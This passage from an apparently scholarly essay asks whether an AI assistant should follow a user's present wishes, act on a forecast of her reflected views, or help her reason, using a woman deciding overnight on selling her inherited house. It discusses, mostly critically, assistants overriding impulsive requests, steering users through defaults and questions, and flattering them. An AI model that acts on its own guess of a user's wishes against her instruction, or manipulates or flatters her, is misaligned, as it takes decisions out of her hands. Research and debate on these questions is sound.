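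That limit narrows the case for acting on reflected judgment more than it first appears to. If Ines would readily agree once she heard the explanation, the assistant can normally just explain, so acting on its own estimate matters mainly when it can't reach her. Suppose she is asleep and the buyer offers to wait until Friday if someone confirms within the hour that she is still interested. She would almost certainly want the assistant to confirm, and doing so commits her to nothing. The assistant might also predict that after months of grieving she would be glad to have sold, but that is well beyond what she would readily agree to tonight.

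### Listening harder for "no"

Yudkowsky also gave extrapolated selves more power to stop things than to start them. As distance, muddle and spread increase, an extrapolation's power to justify doing something should fall quickly, while its power to justify preventing something should fall much more slowly. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecake that exists. It also takes less influence over people to keep them out of a narrow range of outcomes than to steer them into one.

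Later in the same paper he made this rule optional, because he worried that humanity would find an AI's design too hard to change if it required broad agreement from the start. That concern has little to do with house sales, so the rule may suit an ordinary assistant better than it suited the project he wrote it for.

If the assistant is 80% confident that Ines would be glad in a year to have sold, the rule bars it from selling on the basis of that forecast. If she types "accept" at eleven at night and the assistant is 80% confident that she will regret it, the forecast justifies warning her and checking before it sends anything. Under the friend's limit, it should send the acceptance once she has understood the concern and repeated her instruction, however sure it is that she will regret it.

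When the buyer refuses to wait, it is less clear what a veto would protect. If Ines accepts, she loses the house, but if she lets the offer lapse, she may lose her chance of a good sale. Caution usually favours keeping the house, because she can look for another buyer but would struggle to get the house back. But if her creditors would force a sale at a lower price next month, a future Ines might object just as strongly to doing nothing.

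### Nudges

Governments and employers have used a milder form of the same idea for years. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised it in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge presents a choice in a way that predictably affects what people do, without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. For example, a cafeteria can put fruit at eye level, or an employer can enrol new staff in a pension plan and let them opt out. Thaler and Sunstein say nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

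The nudger uses an estimate of people's considered preferences to decide which option to encourage, but leaves the choice to them. Plain preference satisfaction gives an employer little guidance on whether to make enrolment the default. Many staff will stay in the plan if that is the default and stay out if it isn't, so their behaviour alone doesn't show which they prefer. If the employer guesses wrong, anyone who notices can easily opt out.

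Defaults work partly because people leave them alone, though, so some people may not notice that the plan doesn't suit them and may stay in it for years. An employee may also approve of the plan after a year because she has got used to smaller pay packets, in which case the nudge has helped to produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. Asking people beforehand is a better check. In Save More Tomorrow, a scheme Thaler designed with the economist Shlomo Benartzi, employees agree in advance to save part of their future pay rises.

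Ines's assistant could nudge her by drafting a request for an extension and placing it above the accept and refuse buttons. It could also hold her acceptance for ten minutes in case she wants to cancel. Both nudges use a guess about what she would want after reflection, and do her little harm if the guess is wrong. Unlike a cafeteria, the assistant can tailor the nudge to her, which should improve its guesses but also makes it easier to steer her without her noticing.

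### What Americans told researchers in 2022 and 2023

Whatever its philosophical merits, an AI that acts on reflected judgment would need people to accept the results. Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022), in *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, surveyed about 1,000 people in the United States, recruited through an online platform and not nationally representative. Participants gave their views on eight disputed moral questions, including abortion and eating meat. They then rated seven ways of arriving at good social policy:

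- a representative body, such as an elected government
- debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree
- thinking about the issue for a very long time
- choosing what maximises happiness
- choosing what most people consent to
- a team of world-class experts
- agreement among the participant's friends and family

On average, participants favoured most of these procedures. They liked democracy best, and their support for experts and for friends and family was closer to neutral. Support rose when the researchers described a future society of highly intelligent, educated and well-meaning people. It fell when they added that the procedure had reached a conclusion opposite to the participant's own belief, and fell further when that belief was about abortion. Even then, average support stayed positive for every procedure except friends and family.

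There are reasons to discount this surprising degree of tolerance. Survey participants tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Most participants here also expected the procedures to produce outcomes closer to their own views, and those who expected this more strongly tended to be more supportive, though the correlations were below 0.5. In a follow-up, Hobbhahn and colleagues reworded the questions to try to overturn the result. Support weakened when the decision-makers held moral or political beliefs opposed to the participant's. When the decision-makers were intelligent, benevolent AIs, participants on average no longer agreed that the procedures would produce good policy.

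In 2023 the same researchers published a third survey, this time about AI directly. They had run it before the release of ChatGPT, so few of the 1,000 US participants can have had much experience of AI assistants. Participants considered a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot worker, all far more intelligent than people and very good at carrying out the intent of their instructions. For each, they rated five sources of instructions, saying in one version how the AI should work and in another how far they would trust it. From most to least popular, the overall ranking was:

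1. The AI considers many possible outcomes and does what it believes is best for society.
2. The AI asks a wide range of people what they prefer, or does what it believes its users would do if they had a very long time to think. These two options came out roughly level.
3. The AI follows its users' own values.
4. The AI follows whatever its maker wants.

Users' own values did well for the assistant and the robot but poorly for the government adviser, which suggests that people want a decision that affects everyone to be based on more than one user's opinion.

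The researchers took the ranking as a sign that the public might accept AI that follows a process of reflection. The ranking gives weaker support to someone in Ines's position. Only one option described users' reflected judgment, and it ranked below an option in which the AI judges what is best for society, whatever its users might come to think. The researchers also told participants to assume an extremely wise AI, so participants didn't have to consider that the AI might guess wrong about what they would want.

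The more recent experiment by Park and colleagues is less encouraging. Participants refused to let a personalised AI adviser act for them more often than they refused to consult one. If people are wary of an AI that acts on values they have stated, they may well be warier of one that acts on views they have not yet formed.

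## The case for helping people think and leaving the decision to them

On this third position, the assistant treats Ines's leaning towards a sale as a view she is still working out. It tries to help her get further tonight than she would alone, and then does what she decides. It doesn't have to predict where her thinking would end, because she does the thinking herself.

The third position agrees with the case for present judgment that the decision is hers, but it holds that the assistant owes her more help before she makes it. A defender of present judgment would let the assistant mention local prices or correct the mistake about the tax. The third position treats helping her think as part of the assistant's job, so the assistant should also notice that she has gone over her debts several times but hardly considered what she would lose.

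### Does it matter who works out the answer?

One argument for helping Ines reach her own conclusion, rather than giving her one, comes from a debate about moral testimony. Suppose again that she once promised a cousin the first chance to buy, and wonders whether she may sell to someone else. She could ask a wise friend or a reliable assistant and accept the answer. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) calls such an answer *pure moral testimony* if it comes without reasons. Few people would object if Ines took a surveyor's word about the roof, but many philosophers find it odd for an adult to settle a moral question this way.

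Hills explains the oddity by separating moral knowledge from *moral understanding*, which is a grasp of why something is right or wrong. She defines that grasp as a set of abilities. If Ines understands why she should offer the house to her cousin first, she can follow someone else's explanation, give one in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reason, and supply the reason for the conclusion. She can also draw conclusions and supply reasons in similar cases. An assistant that only told her the promise was binding might give her knowledge, but she still might not be able to judge whether the promise would bind her if the cousin had moved abroad, or whether it covered the furniture. People mostly acquire such abilities by practice.

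Hills also thinks understanding affects the moral worth of what people do. She imagines a shopkeeper who gives customers the correct change only because someone told him it was right. His motives may be good and he does the right thing, but he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right.

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that people rely on others' moral judgment all the time, and often wisely. A couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. Since they stand to gain if the answer is yes, they have good reason to trust a friend's judgment over their own. The friend may also be better at recognising unfairness, as some doctors are better at reading X-rays. Some examples of relying on moral advice are disturbing, but Sliwa thinks the reliance itself is not the reason. If a man phones a friend to ask whether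 he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child, we are troubled that he needed to ask.

Sliwa seems right about the wedding. Hills concedes much of the point, accepting that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do, though she considers this less than ideal. People can also accept an answer now and come to understand it later. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) argues that even if understanding is worth more than knowledge, it doesn't follow that people would understand more by disregarding reliable testimony. For example, a trainee who asks a senior colleague about an X-ray gets an answer and gradually learns to read the pictures.

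The debate therefore gives an assistant a good reason to explain its opinion but only a weak reason to withhold it. Hills objects to bare verdicts but approves of advice that the listener assesses critically. Ines's assistant could say that it thinks the promise still binds her, explain why, and ask whether she sees it differently. But in her later *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa criticises Hills for neglecting the role of first-person experience. If Ines has never given up a home, she may not be able to understand everything she needs to tonight, however well the assistant explains it.

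### A Socratic assistant

The most detailed design for an assistant of this kind predates today's chatbots. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) wanted AI to improve people's moral reasoning. They rejected what they called exhaustive enhancement, in which a machine makes the moral decisions and people obey. They were also dissatisfied with proposals in which users rank their values and the machine recommends whatever fits the ranking, because users then only have to accept or reject the result. Ines might rank family above money, be advised to refuse, and never ask whether keeping an empty house does anything for her family.

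In the Socratic design, the user answers first, the machine examines the answer, and the user makes the final decision. The machine checks the answer for factual errors, unclear words and faulty logic, and compares it with ethical theories and common opinion in case the user has overlooked something. Sensors would let it warn her when she is tired, hungry or in a noisy room. Once she has decided, it advises her on how to carry out the decision.

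Suppose Ines says she ought to sell the house because keeping it would be selfish. The assistant might ask who would be worse off if she kept it, and whether she would call her cousin selfish for doing the same. It might point out that she owes the inheritance tax either way, and that she has been awake since five. If she then decided to ask for more time, the assistant would help her word the message.

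The follow-up paper *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) argues that AI could do more than human teachers to improve people's morality only if it aimed to strengthen their capacity to decide reflectively, rather than to influence their behaviour directly. But in the original proposal, Lara and Deckers expected their assistant to be more persuasive than human advisers, partly because users would take pride in conclusions that felt like their own. They also suggested that users would trust software more if its personality resembled theirs. Such persuasiveness is worrying in an assistant meant to leave decisions to people. If the assistant led Ines to a mistaken conclusion, her pride in having reached it herself would make the mistake harder to notice. When such influence becomes manipulation is a separate question.

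### Summaries, questions about values and opposing arguments

Researchers have built assistants that help with parts of thinking through a decision. Some gather the considerations in one place, some ask the person what matters to her, and some argue against the option she prefers.

| What the assistant does | What it might say to Ines tonight |
|---|---|
| Summarises the considerations | "Selling would clear your debts. Similar houses have sold for more. You owe the inheritance tax whether or not you sell." |
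| Asks what matters to her | "If the debts disappeared tomorrow, would you still want to sell? What would you miss?" |
| States the strongest opposing case | "You lean towards selling. The best reason to wait is that you could find another buyer but probably couldn't get this house back." |

*Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a summarising assistant called SERA. Many participants said that its short comparisons reduced the strain of deciding. Others preferred their own reasoning, and some doubted that SERA was impartial. That doubt was reasonable, because whoever writes a summary chooses what to leave out. People with a rational decision style and people who tend to avoid decisions both used SERA slightly more than others. Those who avoid decisions might use another summary to put off choosing.

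*PreCare* (2025) tested a program with AI assistants that help people plan their future medical care, which involves asking what they value. Twelve people used the program both with and without the assistants. They wrote an average of about 358 words with the assistants and 88 without, and 11 preferred having them. Participants also rated the version with assistants higher for exploring their values and for confidence in their decisions. The trial shows that questions get people to say more, but not whether they make better decisions, because nobody can easily check whether a care plan is the right one.

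An assistant can combine these methods. In *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026), students studied climate change with a chatbot that asked for evidence, raised counterarguments they had missed, and had them compare options against stated criteria, but refused to make the decision for them. The students first learned how to check its claims against sources and why a fluent answer may be wrong. Ines would need some of the same training, because an assistant's questions can contain false claims as easily as its answers can.

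### What happens when the assistant holds back its answer

The closest test of this position is an investment study by Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*. Each of the 21 participants built a portfolio from 31 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share, for an imaginary, rather cautious 40-year-old. Nearly all of them had invested in such funds before. They first worked without AI, then revised the portfolio twice, once with each of two assistants, in random order. RecommendAI suggested funds to buy or sell when participants pressed a button. ExtendAI gave no help until participants had written down a plan and their reasons. It then added comments to their text that pointed out risks and gaps but usually didn't name funds to buy.

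| Result | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for the round | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Average rise in number of countries in the portfolio | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Felt confident in their decisions | 67% | 86% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing how the portfolio performed | 67% | 43% |
| Found the assistant helpful | 81% | 71% |
| Said it gave them new insights | 52% | 67% |

Reicherts and colleagues conclude that ExtendAI led to slightly better outcomes, but their evidence is thin. They judged outcomes by how well participants spread their investments, which was better across countries with ExtendAI but slightly worse across sectors. The differences were small compared with the variation between participants, and the researchers ran no significance tests. Participants split evenly over which assistant they preferred.

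The figures for time and influence are more informative. Participants spent 8.4 minutes writing their plans for ExtendAI, which accounts for almost all of the extra time. When they used RecommendAI, 45% of their trades came straight from its suggestions, while 23% of their trades with ExtendAI departed from the plan they had written. These percentages measure different things, but they are consistent with the idea that people keep more of their own view if they commit to it first. The study can't show whether writing the plan or reading the comments helped more. If it was the writing, Ines could get much of the benefit by writing without AI. Participants were also choosing for an imaginary client whose goals were listed on a card, so they never had to work out what they themselves wanted.

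Reicherts and colleagues also describe an earlier study of airline pilots. The pilots relied less blindly on an AI that gave them relevant information throughout a decision than on one that recommended an airport. They decided faster when the AI did both. So help with thinking does not always slow decisions down, at least for experts with well-defined goals.

People don't always prefer the assistant they learn from. *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025) gave instructors a Socratic chatbot and one that gave long explanations. They typically sent 10 messages to the Socratic one and 4 to the other, and more of them said the Socratic one had taught them something. But only 39% said they preferred the same chatbot they had learned from. Those who wanted an answer straight away liked the longer explanations.

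The evidence on satisfaction is mixed. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), an experiment on high-stakes decisions, participants were slightly less satisfied when AI-generated questions were added, but the difference was well within chance. The researchers suggest that questions may reduce trust in an AI somewhat by leading users to examine its recommendations more critically. That is a benefit if the recommendations are poor. Some people interviewed for *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) wanted hints first and the answer later. One asked for an option to see the answer, "but not from the beginning".

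### Users who would rather hear yes

Given the choice, many people prefer an AI that agrees with them. In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The flattering AI was the choice of 54.6%. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. They apparently knew they were choosing to feel understood rather than to get better advice.

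Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that developers have built this preference into their products. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of single replies, which rewards replies that please people at the time. If a user keeps asking whether someone who has stopped texting is still interested, "They're probably just busy" is a kind reply once, but repeated for weeks it keeps the user from facing the truth. Training on ratings of single replies would not penalise that pattern.

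Anderson and colleagues object in particular to an idea of autonomy that amounts to "do what I say". Under this idea, an assistant respects users by complying, and its only alternative is to refuse. They think this abandons users just when users need someone to question them. If Ines typed "tell me it's fine to sell", a compliant assistant would say so, but that wouldn't help her work out whether it was.

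Their remedy is an opt-in mode that developers would train and test on later outcomes such as regret, clarity and progress towards goals. Users would pick a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The coach would have to explain its objections using evidence or the user's own stated goals, and the user could overrule it or switch modes.

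This respects users' choices better than training every assistant to be stern, but training on regret is risky. As with the pension default, people may approve of a choice only because they have got used to it. An assistant could also reduce Ines's regret by talking her out of it afterwards. And whoever decides which later feelings count as success is already judging what users would want on reflection.

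Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that developers have concentrated on preventing harm and should also build AI that actively helps people flourish. Their group includes university researchers and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They want AI to act like a good lawyer or doctor, who uses superior knowledge to help clients but leaves the final choice to them. They call this *scaffolded autonomy*. One test is whether people who use an assistant become able to do the task without it.

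Laukkonen and colleagues know that this could turn into paternalism. They accept guidance that a user has authorised to align her actions with her deeper goals, and reject guidance towards goals someone else has set for her. But they suggest that an assistant could use its memory to prioritise a user's long-term projects and reflective values over her impulsive requests. If an assistant decided for itself which of Ines's requests were impulsive, it would be acting on its estimate of what she would think after reflection. Laukkonen and colleagues ask when an AI may resist a person's stated wishes for the sake of her long-term flourishing, but leave the question open. Anderson and colleagues concede that even a mode people choose can steer them through its defaults and labels, and they want developers to audit those too.

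Letting people switch modes does not remove the difficulty. If Ines can turn off the coach as soon as it annoys her, she is back to relying on her present judgment, but if she can't, the assistant is imposing help on her. The limit would at least be her own if she agreed in advance that the coach may raise one serious objection to any sale before she switches it off, much as employees in Save More Tomorrow commit to saving future pay rises.

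### Questions also steer, and they take time

An assistant can influence Ines's decision even if it only asks questions. "What would you miss?" directs her towards keeping the house, and "What would you do with the money?" directs her towards selling. If Slovic is right that people construct preferences while answering questions, the order of the questions could also affect her answer. The assistant can reduce the effect by asking about both options and telling her why it is asking. It can't remove the effect by saying nothing, because then she thinks only about what was already on her mind.

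Even the simplest Socratic questions assume some values. Lara and Deckers want their assistant to press users to make their moral judgments consistent under one ultimate standard. But they also argue in the same paper that someone who sees no value in consistency makes no logical error. Ines might believe that she owes something to her parents' memory and something to her own health, with no single standard that ranks the two. An assistant that kept demanding one would push her towards a particular view of ethics.

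The assistant should ask some people fewer questions. If Ines has thought about the sale for a month and wants the message sent, Socratic questions would get in her way. If she asks what the assistant thinks, it should tell her and explain why.

The deadline is less of a problem than it seems. Participants took about 17 minutes with ExtendAI, and Ines has that long if she starts before half past eleven. The assistant can also offer help before it finishes its questions. In one design from *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a health assistant shows its current answer in one column and its clarifying questions in another, so a user who runs out of time still has an answer. Ines's assistant could keep a draft request for an extension on the screen while they talk.

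She can't settle what the house means to her in 17 minutes, and an assistant that tried to get her there would waste that time. It would do better to ask whether, if the buyer refuses to wait, she would rather lose him or risk selling too soon. She can probably answer that tonight, and if she then falls asleep, the assistant won't have to rely on a default or a guess.

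## Whether there is one reflected view, and whether it can be predicted

Ines can say tonight whether she would rather lose the buyer or risk selling too soon. For an assistant to act on her reflected judgment instead, there would have to be a view of the sale that she would reach if she thought for long enough, and the assistant would have to know what it was. Several philosophers doubt that such views exist. Researchers have mostly tested whether relatives and computers can predict the answers people give today, which is easier than predicting their reflected views.

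### Lives that have to be lived to be understood

Railton's idealized adviser knows everything about a person's situation, including what each of her options would be like. In the mid-1990s, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati each questioned whether one mind could hold all that knowledge. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) recalls his example of the first kiss. Nobody could sample all her possible first kisses and then compare them, because by the later ones she would already have kissed someone.

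A fully informed Ines would have the same trouble. She would need to know firsthand how it feels to grow old in her parents' rooms, and how it feels to have left them so long ago that she rarely thinks of them. But if she vividly remembered growing old there, she couldn't experience the second life as someone who had really left would.

The adviser might instead live each life in turn, with amnesia in between, and recover all the memories at the end. In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author explain why Sobel thought this would fail. Remembering a life is different from living it, especially for someone whose outlook has changed greatly since. The process might drive the adviser mad. She might also get so used to a perfect existence that she judged her ordinary self better off dead. And since a person's outlook changes over time, she would have a different adviser for each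 stage of her life, and these advisers might disagree.

Rosati's worry was about character. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, contrasts picking liquorice ice cream over peach with deciding whether to live with close attention to other people's feelings or with wilful blindness to them. The first choice leaves a person's tastes as they were, while the second also involves deciding which sensitivities to develop and which to stifle. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own left to prefer one of them. Rosati also doubted that the real person has to care what her adviser wants. If Ines lacks the adviser's empathy, she may be as unmoved by the advice as someone who hates chocolate would be by the cravings of an imaginary self obsessed with it.

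Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about her options, not to theories that ask what she would want if she knew as much as she was capable of knowing. Rosati herself wrote of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and has the available information. For Ines, that might mean a few nights' sleep, a surveyor's report and a talk with her cousin, all of which she could have by next month.

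crazy88 and the co-author suggest a parliament for handling advisers who disagree. A computer would simulate versions of the person extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and some of them would vote and trade with one another. No version would have to live every life. They concede that the members would have to be chosen carefully, since a parliament drawn at random could have a mad majority. They present the idea as a way to estimate what someone values, so it can be useful without being perfect. But producing a single answer by vote doesn't show that the person had one before the vote, and a different voting rule might produce another.

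### Why correct preferences at all?

The philosopher David Enoch raised a more basic problem in *Why Idealize?* (2005). People who base a person's good on her preferences usually think that something is good for her because she wants it, so it is unclear why they should correct what she wants. Sobel quotes Enoch's comparison with a watch. We check a watch's battery because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch is more likely to show it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to check. Enoch suspected that philosophers who correct preferences either believe in a good independent of preferences or are adjusting their theory to avoid implausible results. He conceded that his argument does not trouble those who openly revise our ordinary ideas about value, and Sobel notes that many philosophers who correct preferences do this.

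Sobel's main reply is that people can be right or wrong about what each option would actually be like. He gives the example of a careful ice-cream tasting. The organisers vary the order of the flavours, have the tasters cleanse their palates and make sure that no lingering toothpaste spoils the first flavour. They do this so that each taster responds to the flavour itself, and they needn't have any idea which flavour will win. Similarly, a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, doesn't want the marriage she would actually get.

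This answers Enoch, but it justifies less correction than many defenders of idealized preferences want. It supports telling Ines about the market and having her picture the house in winter. It gives no reason to make her less sentimental, since a sentimental person can still see clearly what a house is like. So Yudkowsky's clause about becoming more the people we wished we were needs a separate defence.

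### Different ways of reflecting

Even if everyone agrees that Ines should think carefully and with good information, somebody has to decide how. She might spend a month in the house sorting through her parents' letters, or a month with an accountant planning the rest of her working life. She would learn only true things either way, but she could easily reach opposite views. Doing both might not settle the matter, because the first month could affect how she thinks during the second.

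Ines could choose the kind of reflection she trusts most, but she may be as torn about that as she is about the house. If we ask which kind she would choose after reflection, we then have to ask how she should reflect before choosing. Her later approval would also be weak evidence that she had chosen well, since a man brainwashed by a cult would probably approve of what the cult had done to him.

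Horne calls this an underdetermination problem and considers two solutions, one democratic and one modelled on trusteeship. Horne concludes that the actual self is completely free to choose which ideal self to give authority to. If so, when Ines chooses between the letters and the accountant, she is partly deciding what sort of person to become. An assistant that simulated the month with the accountant and acted on the result would make that decision for her, even if the simulation were flawless.

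The best reply for a defender of reflected judgment is to give up the claim to a single view and argue that ways of reflecting that disagree about the sale can still agree on a good deal. Whether she reflected with the letters or with the accountant, Ines would stop counting the inheritance tax against the house, and she would be sorry to discover after a sale that the neighbours had got far more. When nearly every sensible way of thinking leads to the same conclusion, it hardly matters which one the assistant imagines, but when their conclusions differ, there may be nothing for it to discover. Somebody still has to decide which ways are sensible, but it is much easier to rule out a cult than to decide whether the letters or the accounts are the better guide.

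### Is there a rational self underneath?

When someone's choices are inconsistent, many behavioural economists treat the inconsistency as a mistake and try to work out what she would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They object that economists assume the inner agent is rational without trying to describe its psychology.

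One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Researchers gave some students a mug and asked whether they would sell it back at various prices. They asked other students to choose between a mug and the same sums of money. Every student would leave with either a mug or cash, but the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. The difference looks irrational, but the experiment doesn't show whether the sellers' figure is too high or the choosers' too low. In another experiment, workers chose a free snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, but this doesn't show which snack a given worker really prefers.

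Ines already owns the house, so she may resemble the students who already had mugs. She might refuse to sell it for a sum she would never pay to buy it back. An economist could point out the inconsistency but couldn't tell her whether to trust her selling price or her buying price.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends correcting people's preferences without the odd assumption that each person has another agent inside. It appeals to structural rationality, which is roughly about whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which is about how she reasons. But a student who always valued the mug at $3 would be just as coherent as one who always valued it at $7, so we can't choose between the two values on coherence alone.

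Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. When households pay one supplier more than another charges for the same energy, it is reasonable to assume that they would prefer the lower bill. Ines's error about the tax is the same kind of mistake. What the house is worth to her is more like the price of the mug, and an assistant that corrected both in the same way would be treating her valuation of the house as a matter of fact.

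### Does reflection remove the effect of order?

If careful thought led people to a settled view, those who think harder or know the subject better should be less swayed by irrelevant details. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

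Participants first judged stories in which someone kills one person to save five from a runaway boxcar. In Switch, he diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack where it kills one person. In Push, he pushes a hiker into its path. In Drop, he pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Each participant read Switch and one of the other two, in random order. Participants then read about disasters and chose between a programme that would save a fixed number of people and a gamble that would save the same number on average. The researchers described the outcomes either by how many people would be saved or by how many would die.

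| What Schwitzgebel and Cushman counted | One presentation | The other presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who rated Push and Switch the same | 24% (Switch first) | 45% (Push first) |
| Participants who rated Drop and Switch the same | 46% (Switch first) | 70% (Drop first) |
| Philosophers who chose the gamble in their first disaster | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") |
| Other participants who chose the gamble in their first disaster | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") |

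The researchers told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the boxcar stories as the others did. Only 39% of them rated the two stories the same, compared with 54% of the others, so the instructions did affect their judgments. But order and wording influenced them just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or who said they already had stable opinions, were no less influenced. Among philosophy professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two stories the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. There were only 99 of these professors, too few to show that they were more susceptible than other philosophers.

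A minute or two of thought about an imaginary boxcar is weak evidence of what people would conclude after thinking for a month about their own house. Other results are less discouraging. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of the stories substantially influenced which general principles philosophers endorsed. In the later study, the order made almost no difference to philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect (59% endorsed it with one order and 62% with the other).

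In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested how five kinds of framing affected moral philosophers and laypeople. By a strict statistical test, philosophers were susceptible to one and laypeople to two. This is weak evidence that philosophers are less susceptible, because the overall difference between the groups was not significant, and one of the two effects on laypeople would no longer be significant after correcting for multiple tests. The experiments can't show that longer reflection would fail to converge, but they make it risky to assume that Ines would reach the same view whether she began with her debts or with her memories.

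### Opinions before and after informed discussion

Deliberative polls give people more time and better information. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method. Researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. They then repeat the survey. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that 175 Pennsylvanians answered the same 65 questions before and after deliberating at an event in Philadelphia in June 2025.

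People's views sometimes move closer together during deliberation. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) examined four American polls held between 2019 and 2023 and found that the average gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, a small but real change.

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) reports on two online polls spanning 32 countries, with 6,342 people in 2022 and 1,529 in 2023. People who deliberated converged on some questions and moved apart on others. Opinions in the control groups consistently moved closer together even though those groups only answered the survey twice, so convergence is poor evidence of reflection.

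Goyal and colleagues also measured whether people kept their places relative to one another. If everybody moves two points towards a proposal, or halfway towards the average, the ranking from strongest opponent to strongest supporter stays the same. Their measure, Kendall's rank correlation, equals 1 when the ranking is unchanged and falls as people change places. It was lower among those who deliberated than among the controls on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. Discussion therefore did more than pull everyone towards the middle, because some former sceptics ended up more supportive than some former supporters.

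For a third event, Goyal and colleagues compared the transcripts of 116 small groups with changes in their members' opinions. The more support members expressed for a proposal, the further their group moved towards it, and the link was stronger when speakers gave good justifications. Members who had said nothing on the topic tended to move as well. New information had no comparable effect. The organisers had assigned people to groups at random, so a person's final opinion may have depended partly on which group they were in. But the link is only a correlation, and some groups may have heard better arguments.

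There is also evidence that different kinds of discussion push people in similar directions. Hewitt and colleagues assigned 4,088 Americans to chat with one of six AI models. Three-quarters were assigned to discuss policies from the earlier polls, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest to discuss travel. Average opinions in the policy group tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls, while the travel group showed no such pattern. This gives some support to looking for what many ways of reflecting have in common. But the chats did not narrow the gap between the parties as the polls had, and an average can rise while many individuals move the other way. An assistant could not predict how deliberation would affect Ines's view of her house just from how it usually affects people's views on tax.

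### Predicting one person's answers

Doctors often must work out what a patient who can no longer communicate would have chosen, and they usually ask a relative. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined circumstances and their surrogates guessed the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment with them. In 2000, Smucker and colleagues found that guessing whatever most elderly patients prefer was about as accurate as asking the surrogate a patient had picked.

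With results like these in mind, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor* in 2014, which would estimate a patient's wishes from what similar people say they want. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on material such as the patient's own emails and records of past decisions. They argued that it was feasible and desirable but did not report testing it.

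In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested how well a language model could imitate particular people. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then gave the model each transcript and had it answer a standard social survey as that person. The model matched about 69% of people's answers. The people themselves repeated only about 81% of their answers two weeks later, so the model did about 85% as well as they did.

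Peng and colleagues got much weaker results in 2025 with simulated copies of people who had each answered more than 500 questions. Across 19 studies, the correlation between a person's answers and those of her copy averaged only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. The two findings are compatible because a model can match many survey answers by giving the most common ones, but it can achieve a high correlation of this kind only by predicting how one person differs from another. Ines's assistant would need to predict those differences. Newer models have since surpassed the ones both teams used, so today's assistants may well do better.

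A better model would still have to predict what people would say after long reflection, which is harder. All these researchers scored predictions only against what people said when asked. A model could predict every answer Ines would give tonight without predicting how a month with her parents' letters would change them. If it imitated her perfectly, it would also repeat her mistake about the tax.

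A proper test would have to compare a forecast with what the person later concludes. Researchers could record the forecast without showing it to her, let her think for several weeks and then ask for her view. The system that made the forecast could not take part in her reflection, because an assistant that changes her preferences can make its own prediction come true. Even then, a correct forecast would show only where one course of reflection had led, and researchers would need many forecasts to tell whether the system was reliable or had been right by chance.

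### What the assistant could claim to know about Ines

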